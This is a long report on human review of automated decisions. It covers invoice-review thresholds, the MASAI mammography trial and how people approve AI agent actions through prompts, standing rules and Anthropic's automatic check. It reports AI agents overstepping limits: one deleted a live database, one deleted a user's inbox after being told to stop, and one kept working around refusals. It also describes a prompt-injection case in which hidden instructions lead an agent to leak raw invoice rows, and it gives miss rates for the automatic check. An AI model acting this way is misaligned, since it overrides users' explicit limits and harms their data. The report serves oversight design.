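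Written rules can catch some cases that a model handles badly without any sign of doubt. The office might escalate every invoice from a new supplier, or any amount more than three times what the supplier usually charges. Anyone can read such a rule and see why an invoice reached the clerk. The office should measure how often the invoices each rule picks out are wrong. At a catch rate of one half and the average loss, a rule is worth its cost only if at least one in 50 of those invoices is wrong. Rules also tend to pile up, because people add one after each embarrassing mistake and have no reason to remove the old ones.

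A more ambitious method is learning to defer, which means training a system to predict when a person would do better. A confidence score estimates only whether the machine will be wrong. The benefit of a review also depends on whether the clerk would notice, and that can vary a lot between invoices:

- A smudged scan might have a 20% chance of being misread. If the clerk cannot read it either and catches only 5% of such errors, reviewing it prevents an average loss of 2 euros.
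- A possible duplicate might have only a 3% chance of being wrong. If the clerk can look up last month's payment and catches 90% of such errors, reviewing it prevents 5.40 euros.

Checking the duplicate is the better use of her time, although the system is much more likely to be wrong about the scan. To learn to tell such cases apart, a system needs past cases with the machine's answer, the clerk's answer and the correct answer. An office that has just automated its invoices may have plenty of these, but it gets fewer new ones as clerks do less of the work. The system also learns from the answers of particular clerks, so it may send cases to the wrong place after an experienced clerk leaves.

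### When the estimate is wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed they were fully known, but that in real problems they usually aren't. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections when the estimates contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class a system can choose. Similarly, if an office knew that its system was overconfident about invoices in foreign currencies, it could set a lower threshold for them.

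Confident errors are harder to deal with when nobody knows about them. Suppose a large supplier changes its invoice layout and prints the amount without tax where the total used to be. The system reads the wrong figure clearly and estimates only a 0.1% risk of error. If the supplier sends 30 invoices a day, the office makes 30 wrong payments a day, and lowering the review threshold from 1.5% to 1% would catch none of them. A second model could misread the new layout in the same way. Matching the amount to an order should catch the change, but only for invoices that have an order.

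The mix of incoming invoices can also shift. Suppose the error rate among the 850 low-risk invoices rises from about 0.6% to 2%, while their scores stay the same. Those invoices now contain 17 errors instead of five. Selective review with a catch rate of one half would then cost 5,125 euros a day, compared with 4,700 for reviewing everything. The clerk would see nothing unusual, because the 150 invoices she reviews have not changed. The office can discover the problem only by checking some of the invoices that skip review.

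Mammography, the X-ray screening of breasts for cancer, provides figures on both problems. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial system that scores each examination from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. A threshold that suited one version might therefore not suit the other. Interval cancers are those that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the examinations with these cancers. Some of the cancers may not have been visible yet, but a programme that gave extra attention only to the top score would have given none to the other 55%.

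### The MASAI mammography trial

In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each examination. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI score could be used to choose which examinations needed the second reading. The trial is unusually good evidence on selective review because the researchers randomly assigned cases to it and then waited to see what it had missed.

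*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which an AI system's scores determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI-supported group, the system scored each examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The system also flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to call these women back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

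The radiologists could see the score from the start. For examinations scoring 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas on the image, but the radiologists were supposed to read the image before turning on the marks. The software failed for 342 women, whose examinations went back to standard reading. An office needs a similar arrangement for invoices that arrive without a risk score, because a missing score doesn't mean the risk is low.

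| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

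Radiologists in the AI-supported group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with no significant increase in false alarms. These results do not show how many cancers the radiologists missed, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported that outcome.

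The trial tested whether the interval cancer rate under AI-supported screening was no more than 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The new arrangement therefore passed the test, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) overstates the result by saying that AI-supported screening "achieved a 12% reduction".

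Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with AI support. This comparison needs some care because radiologists in the AI-supported group found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might not have caused symptoms within the two-year follow-up, or ever. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. They argue that the additional detection was clinically relevant because it was not concentrated in the least aggressive types.

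A radiologist looked at every woman's examination in MASAI, and for most women the AI score removed only the second reading. These results therefore do not support paying 850 invoices unread. The closest equivalent would be an office where two clerks normally check each invoice and the system selects those that need only one check.

Besides choosing which examinations got a second reading, the trial's AI system marked suspicious areas, so the extra cancers found could be due to the marks. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In one, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and about as many cancers were found as before. In the other, in South Korea, radiologists who already read alone were given AI support, and detection rose by 13.8%. The review advises against averaging the results because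 the studies addressed different questions. For the same reason, a good result from one way of dividing the work is weak evidence for another.

The people and equipment were also unusually uniform. Sixteen radiologists read the images, and all but two had more than five years' experience of screening. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona radiologist commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Images from one type of machine probably change less over 20 months than invoices from thousands of suppliers do. A fraudster might also learn which invoices the office never checks, a risk that was absent from the trial because no one was trying to disguise a tumour as healthy tissue.

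A 44% cut in readings reduces a radiologist's total work by less than 44%. Reading a screening examination takes 30 to 60 seconds, and *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that even halving the readings would reduce the total workload of radiologists at Norwegian breast centres only slightly to moderately. The clerk may likewise spend much of the day on telephone calls and disputes that selective review does not shorten.

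It is safer for an office to copy the MASAI trial's method than to assume its result applies to invoices. The office could randomly assign invoices to full or selective review for a few months, then have someone determine the correct answer for a sample from each group. The sample is needed because suppliers may not report overpayments, and the office has no equivalent of the cancer registers MASAI used to find what screening had missed.

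### When reviewers cannot keep up

The threshold formula assumes that a clerk is available whenever a review is worth 1.50 euros. In practice, cases can arrive faster than people can review them, particularly when AI also speeds up the work that produces the cases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main code.

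The researchers analysed records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer had roughly doubled by April 2026. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. It seems unlikely that reviewers had become twice as quick at careful reading, although an approval without comment can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

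He and colleagues measured the time within which 90% of pull requests were completed. For those with a substantive human review, it was about 63 hours before the increase in volume, peaked near 114 hours, and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more of them were bypassing such review. A manager who watched only the overall figure would have concluded that the review problem was going away.

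The study found no collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a fix after an AI-written change once the researchers allowed for how busy they were. These measures miss many defects, and problems with maintaining the code can take years to appear. Much of the lost review may have been unnecessary, but it is equally possible that its absence has not caused harm yet. The study also covered only one company, which did not limit its spending on AI tools, so reviewers elsewhere may face less pressure.

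He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to monitor which code people no longer look at. At this company, automated review overtook human review within months.

The invoice office faces the same problem on a small scale. Approving 40 large payments takes the clerk two hours, which leaves six hours of an eight-hour day, enough for 120 three-minute reviews. If the system flags 150 other invoices, 30 go unreviewed each day. She could review all 150 by spending 2.4 minutes on each. But if that lowered her catch rate from 50% to below 40%, she would find fewer errors than in 120 three-minute reviews, and the office's records would still show that she had reviewed everything.

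The office can slow the system by holding the 30 unreviewed invoices until the next day. This works for a busy week, as long as the system does not release payments simply because they have waited too long. If the office fell 30 invoices short every day, the backlog would reach 600 after 20 working days and suppliers would start asking for their money. A software company has more room to slow down because it can limit how many changes its AI tools submit each day, while the office cannot limit how many invoices its suppliers send.

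The office could also raise the threshold until only 120 invoices exceed it. Chow's paper also covers this version of the problem, in which the rejection rate is fixed and the aim is to make as few errors as possible. The clerk takes the invoices on which a review is expected to prevent the most loss and stops when her time runs out. Leaving out 30 invoices with a 10% risk costs the office about 300 euros a day in errors she would have caught, and saves 45 euros of review. Somebody with the authority to accept that loss should write down the new threshold, the expected cost and a date for reconsidering it. Otherwise the clerk sets the threshold herself by reading less carefully, and nobody knows what it is.

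Adding a reviewer for an hour and a half a day would cost 45 euros and prevent that 300-euro loss, so it is the best choice in this example. Adding reviewers is less attractive when training takes months or when, as in the software company, the volume of work triples. Then the organisation may need to slow the system while it trains people.

If the queue suddenly jumps, the office should hold the payments and find out what has changed rather than raise the threshold, since a fault in the system could have caused the jump. For example, if the system flags 400 invoices one morning instead of 150, reviewing them would take 20 hours, and raising the threshold to fit the clerk's six hours would let 280 of them through unread.

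## Approving actions: prompts, standing rules and automatic checks

Selective review decides which invoices reach the clerk, but an agent that works on an invoice takes many actions before there is a result for her to review. Suppose the invented office gives an agent the 50 invoices a day that do not match an order. For each one, it might search old emails, open the order, correct a record and write to the supplier. If it sends one supplier another supplier's prices, reviewing the finished invoice is too late to prevent the mistake.

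The office can authorise such actions in three ways. With a permission prompt, a person approves or refuses one action before the agent takes it. A standing rule always allows a kind of action, always forbids it, or requires the agent to ask each time. An automatic check is a separate program or model that allows or blocks an action in place of a human approver. All three are meant to stop overreach, meaning any action beyond what the user asked for or authorised.

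Most products combine these methods. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. They found prompts in 15, written rules in 14, and limits on where the agent may work, such as a single folder, in 16. They judged that prompts protect well but wear people out, that written rules can protect well but are hard for ordinary users to write, and that workspace limits fall in between.

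They also argue that people have to stay involved because only the user knows what the user intended, and they cite as support that none of the 21 systems left that judgement to a model alone. That support is weaker now, because in August 2026 one of the largest vendors made an automatic check the default for many of its users. The argument about intention still stands, since any such check has to infer the user's intention from whatever the user wrote.

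### What one approval covers

The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, shows the prompt that appears before the agent runs a project's tests. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop further prompts for commands of that form, approve it and hand later decisions to the automatic check, or refuse it. Only the first option approves just that one command. The second creates a standing rule, which the user makes in the middle of other work while looking at only one example.

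Wang and colleagues observe that every "always allow" click expands an agent's permissions, and that the products have no orderly way to narrow them again. They cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent made by Replit deleted a live database. The agent was working on a development task, but its configuration also let it write to live data.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it. The commercial agents mostly allowed this, with some odd gaps. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not withdraw a session's access to a folder, and a reopened session kept its old permissions. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode had the opposite problem, requiring approval every time with no way to grant it in advance.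 The tests date from May and June 2026, and the products change quickly. An office can avoid much of this trouble by letting permissions expire at the end of each day unless someone renews them.

A rule also needs a program to enforce it. Many products let users write instructions in a text file, which the agent reads but may not follow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and continued when she told it to stop. Code that blocked the deletion command would have worked however the agent interpreted her instruction.

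Code can apply a rule about a particular tool exactly, but people tend to think in terms of consequences, such as "never delete anything", so something has to decide which tools delete things. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by their consequences. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have covered and stopped 4% that it should not have.

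### Why people approve almost everything

Approval fatigue means that people stop examining requests because they receive so many. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The figure was 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate can result from careful review as well as careless review, so an office should not use it to judge its reviewers. Suppose the office's agent takes 12 actions on each of its 50 daily invoices, or 600 actions a day, and six of them are overreach. A reviewer who rejected only those six would approve 99% of the actions, one percentage point less than a clerk who approved everything without looking.

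People's accounts of their own habits are more informative. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these are self-reports from volunteers, careful readers are probably overcounted. Interviewees mentioned the number of prompts, familiarity and deadlines as reasons for less careful review. One said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

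People still examine some requests more closely than others. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it can miss dangerous requests that look routine.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer) without asking. Many of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to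 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files, a fault that better displays could reduce.

Users can approve fewer actions themselves and still oversee an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users used automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works. These users have moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop"). Monitoring protects them only if they are watching when the agent takes a harmful action, and even then it can delete a folder before anyone can stop it.

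### Approving a plan instead of an action

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task and wait for approval before starting. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions.

People have good reasons to pay more attention to a plan than to a prompt for a single command. A plan arrives once, before the work begins, when changing direction is still easy. It describes a purpose in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. A prompt for one command shows a single step, and whether that step is harmful may depend on the steps before it, the problem named in the title of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026).

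The 39% figure is good evidence that people engage with plans, but weaker evidence that they spot danger in them. A user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design or has just thought of something else. Anthropic does not report the reasons for rejections, how many plans contained something harmful, or how many of the harmful plans users rejected.

Approving a plan is also not enough, because the agent may find halfway through that a step does not work and improvise another. The office therefore has to compare the actions with the plan as they happen, or require a new approval when the plan changes. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake may already have spoiled the later steps. In the invoice office, the clerk could approve a morning plan to contact 40 listed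 suppliers about missing order numbers and hold ten invoices. If the agent then drafts an email to a forty-first supplier, the clerk has to approve that email separately.

### How the automatic check works

Anthropic calls its automatic check "auto mode". Most actions skip it, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). The agent may read and search files without being checked. It may also edit files inside the project folder, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. The check examines all other actions, including shell commands, access to web pages and changes outside the folder.

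For each of these actions, a model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. It decides whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. A general request does not authorise every action that might help fulfil it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent chose the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The check is designed to block such a deletion because the job could belong to someone else.

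The check works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower examination then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic measured both on its own employees' work:

| Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

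The slower stage reduces the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to about 40 in every 10,000, but it also lets more overreach through. Because the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic later strengthened the check after tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The check's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but those attacks were deliberately malicious, so this figure does not replace the 17% for well-meant overreach.

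Anthropic bases its advice on the miss rate. It considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off every permission check, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully examine each action. It does not offer auto mode's check as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it repeated that people should review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

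When the check blocks an action, the agent usually continues the task. It receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get round the block. A false alarm therefore leads to another attempt instead of interrupting the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the process ends.

Human refusals need the same care. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that he had refused several requests while an agent was fixing a fault. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and he could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had tried to set. A plain "no" does not show whether the person objects to one command or to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people state which they mean. For instance, a user who refuses access to a password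 file may want to rule out every method that needs the password.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

To compare the check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

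Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed the same.

The testers would have added little to the check. It blocked 800 commands that they approved, and they refused only six of the 116 that it missed, a smaller share than they refused overall. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. An office that keeps routine prompts as a backup to such a check may gain almost nothing from them, at least if its staff answer them as these testers did.

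That condition matters because the study has several limits. Anthropic conducted it on its own product shortly before making that product the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving a command. Hiding the study's purpose was reasonable, since real users get no warning either, but it means the result describes habitual clicking. The study did not include experts asked to examine each command carefully, so it cannot show that the check is better than such experts. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. It also does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, which affects how much of the decline we can attribute to the number of prompts.

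Anthropic's analysis of real sessions from May and June 2026 found a similar pattern. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, the sample contained only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, tested attacks in which a document or web page contains instructions meant to take over the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With every permission check switched off, such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models an average of 0.09% of the time, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Willison (2026), a software developer who has long written about these attacks, accepts in *Auto mode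 is now the default in Claude Code* that the check is better than asking people to click constantly. But he wants more independent confirmation and notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Standing rules that postpone the decision

Rules made in advance should avoid fatigue, because people decide once, calmly, and the computer then applies the rules. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 scripted actions. Eleven of the actions were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a 35-dollar ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

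Some participants approved or refused each action themselves. Others had a model that let eight actions run and referred ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to them. The rest first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
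| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked about every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Asked when a model referred the action | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking each time (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference between the standing rules and the model's referrals was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The time the rules saved compared with asking each time could also have been due to chance.

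The rules protected people poorly because most of them still required participants to decide each time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreaching actions in this group triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of those. Only 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

That explanation is incomplete, because the group that answered every prompt also decided case by case and did better. Participants with rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw everything. If they had approved each kind of action at the other group's rates, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, about the same as the group that saw everything. Perhaps people who had set rules felt that those rules already protected them, but Yan's data cannot show why they approved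 more. The comparison is also not fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group. The gap was slightly larger among participants recruited before then.

A "never" rule would have worked for at least one category, reading private information. Both attempts were overreach, so the rule would have blocked them without stopping anything useful, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Categories that mixed useful actions with overreach were harder, because "never spend money" would also have stopped the airport ride. Many participants also departed from their earlier views. When they had answered "never" to a similar example before the simulation and then received a prompt, they approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions.

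Software practitioners report firmer limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data and 56.1% said they would never grant full administrator rights. These are questionnaire answers, though, and Yan's participants also held stricter views before they saw the prompts. The practical answer is to turn such a limit into an enforced rule as soon as someone states it.

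The model in Yan's experiment referred every overreaching action to a person, and people approved 46% of those actions. Blocking all ten referred actions would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the 11 useful actions. So an automatic check may lose much of its benefit if it refers suspicious actions to a tired person.

### Why the two catch rates differ

When people had to decide on every action, they refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study and 59.6% of the overreaching actions in Yan's. Fatigue explains only a small part of the difference between the studies, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the session.

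Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, as if they were supervising a new assistant, whereas Anthropic's testers were doing coding work that the prompts interrupted. In flight-simulator experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people also noticed failures far better when monitoring was their only task.

Yan's participants also had reason to expect overreach. Before starting, they answered eight questions about what an assistant might do, including buying things or reading messages without being asked. Seven of the 18 actions that followed were overreach, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session.

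The prompts were also easier to understand. "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" is clear as written, while working out what a shell command does takes some technical knowledge and patience.

Finally, the studies counted different things as a catch. Someone who declined the lounge pass may have noticed that it was outside the task, or may not have wanted to spend 25 dollars. Of the 34 people who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight, 30 approved it, probably because they thought it was helpful. Yan counted these approvals as failures to block overreach, which they were on the strict definition. Anthropic's commands, by contrast, were meant to be dangerous regardless of the tester's preferences.

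Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. An office should not assume that its own catch rate will be 14% or 60%. But it can copy the conditions that made Yan's participants more successful, by sending few requests, wording them plainly and giving the reviewer time to do nothing but review.

### Justified trust or declining scrutiny

A reviewer may approve more of an agent's work because it has proved reliable, which is reasonable, or because she has stopped checking it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish these two causes using 11,429 reviews of AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten such pull requests over about seven months.

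The approval rate for AI-written code rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's period to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The proposals did not become noticeably smaller. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards everyone.

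Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned to trust good work, approved more because their workload grew, or approved out of habit. They favour habit combined with workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because an acceptable proposal needs fewer comments than a faulty one.

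Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date. This counts against the idea that the agents simply improved over those months. It does not rule out justified trust, since people learn from experience which work they can rely on, and some may have learned to give agents clearer tasks. The typical time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in a queue, so it does not show how long anyone spent reading. They acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality. Without one, the approval rate cannot show which explanation is right.

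Planting known errors among the real cases can show whether reviewers are still checking carefully. Mitchell and colleagues propose this as a direct test for weakening judgement, because a fall in disagreement with an agent could reflect either better work or growing acquiescence. A reviewer's trust looks justified if she approves more real work and still catches the planted errors. If she starts missing them, her scrutiny has declined, even if all the real work so far was sound. Anthropic's dangerous command was a test of this kind, and the drop from 17% to 5% is better evidence of declining scrutiny than anything in the GitHub records.

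Once the office has checked that a kind of action is reliable and reversible, it should allow that action by rule and stop asking. Otherwise the clerk learns to approve prompts out of habit, and she will bring that habit to the next dangerous request. But she should make the rule deliberately, away from the queue, with the error record in front of her. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only be tired or facing a deadline. Yan suggests that software could use repeated decisions to propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and the user would then have to confirm it.

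### A procedure for setting permissions

The studies support using all three methods, each for the actions it suits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that software apply prohibitions first, then permissions, and send whatever remains to a person. An organisation can add an automatic check before those remaining actions reach the person. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code works in roughly this order, applying explicit "never" and "ask" rules before the check.

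For the invented office, the 600 daily actions might divide as follows. These figures are assumptions too.

| Action by the agent | Per day | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading invoices, orders and old emails | 480 | Allow |
| Editing draft records that the office can restore | 60 | Allow, inside the invoice folder |
| Writing to suppliers | 50 | Approve in the morning plan, then check automatically |
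| Changing an order or another department's records | 10 | Ask each time |
| Changing bank details, releasing payments or altering its own permissions | None expected | Forbid |

**The office should forbid a few actions outright**, those that the agent never needs and whose harm the office could not undo. Withholding a password is safer than writing a rule, because the agent cannot change bank details in a system it cannot enter. The list of forbidden actions should be short enough that nobody has to suspend it to do ordinary work. According to Anthropic, prohibitions in Claude Code apply even when the user has switched off all other permission checks.

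**Allowing reversible work inside a boundary** removes most of the prompts. The office has to test that it can restore the records and that the boundary covers only the folder the agent needs. A short delay makes some other actions reversible. Yan suggests a countdown during which the user can cancel, which is the same idea as holding payments until five o'clock.

**Systems can ask users to approve plans and rare consequential actions.** *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system that does this for scientific computing jobs. Its agents read logs without asking and work freely in the user's own project folder, but they always need confirmation to submit a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

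Suppose the office clerk takes ten minutes to read the morning plan and three minutes to review each of the ten consequential actions, for a total of 40 minutes a day. Answering 600 prompts at eight seconds each, about the pace of Yan's participants, would take her 80 minutes. She saves 40 minutes and spends three minutes instead of eight seconds on each action that could do real damage.

**The automatic check should block the emails it flags.** If one of the 50 emails each day is overreach and the check misses 17% of such cases, a bad email goes out about every six working days. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the check wrongly blocks about one email a week. The office would need to measure both rates on its own emails, because these are Anthropic's figures from programming. If the office can't accept a bad email about every six working days, a person should approve each email.

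**Repeated blocks should trigger escalation.** Anthropic's limits of three blocks in a row and 20 in total are a reasonable starting point, although it does not publish evidence for those exact numbers. At its reported false-alarm rate, 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions, or 100 days of the office's emails. Three blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance, but they could happen if the agent keeps proposing the same harmless action in slightly different forms or keeps pursuing something it should not do.

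The clerk therefore needs to see the blocked actions together, with the request that led to them, so she can correct the rule or reject the whole approach. If she has gone home, the agent should stop and leave the invoice on hold until morning.

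## Showing reviewers the evidence they need

The clerk now has three minutes for each of the ten consequential actions that reach her in a day. Whether that is enough depends on what she can see. Wang and colleagues found that in most of the 15 agent systems with permission prompts, each prompt covers one command or one call to an outside service, so the reviewer sees little beyond the next step.

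### A permitted step in a forbidden task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and has been told by the user to give the outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions. It then copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer can check all three carefully and still approve sending the raw rows, which the user had ruled out.

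An email to a forbidden address is easier to deal with, because anyone can see the problem in the request itself and a standing rule can block it. In the auditor case the problem lies in how the attachment came about, several steps earlier. The clerk needs four things on her screen to find it:

- the original request in the user's own words, with its restrictions, so that she doesn't have to rely on her memory of it
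- the exact action, meaning the tool, file and recipient that will take effect, with a new approval if any of these changes after she has looked
- the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps, in one statement
- links from that statement to the recorded steps behind it, with any gap in the record marked as a gap

On the paper's own screen for the auditor case, the reviewer reads that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass it to the auditor. This is not labeled as a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the statement with the words "summary totals only" at the top of the same screen.

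### Four versions of the approval screen

The researchers tested this design on 80 volunteers, with 20 people using each of four screens. Each person approved or refused 12 actions, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

The simplest screen showed a short description of the action, like a conventional prompt. The second added the action's exact details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, organised around the consequence of the action.

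| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision | Workload score (out of 100) |
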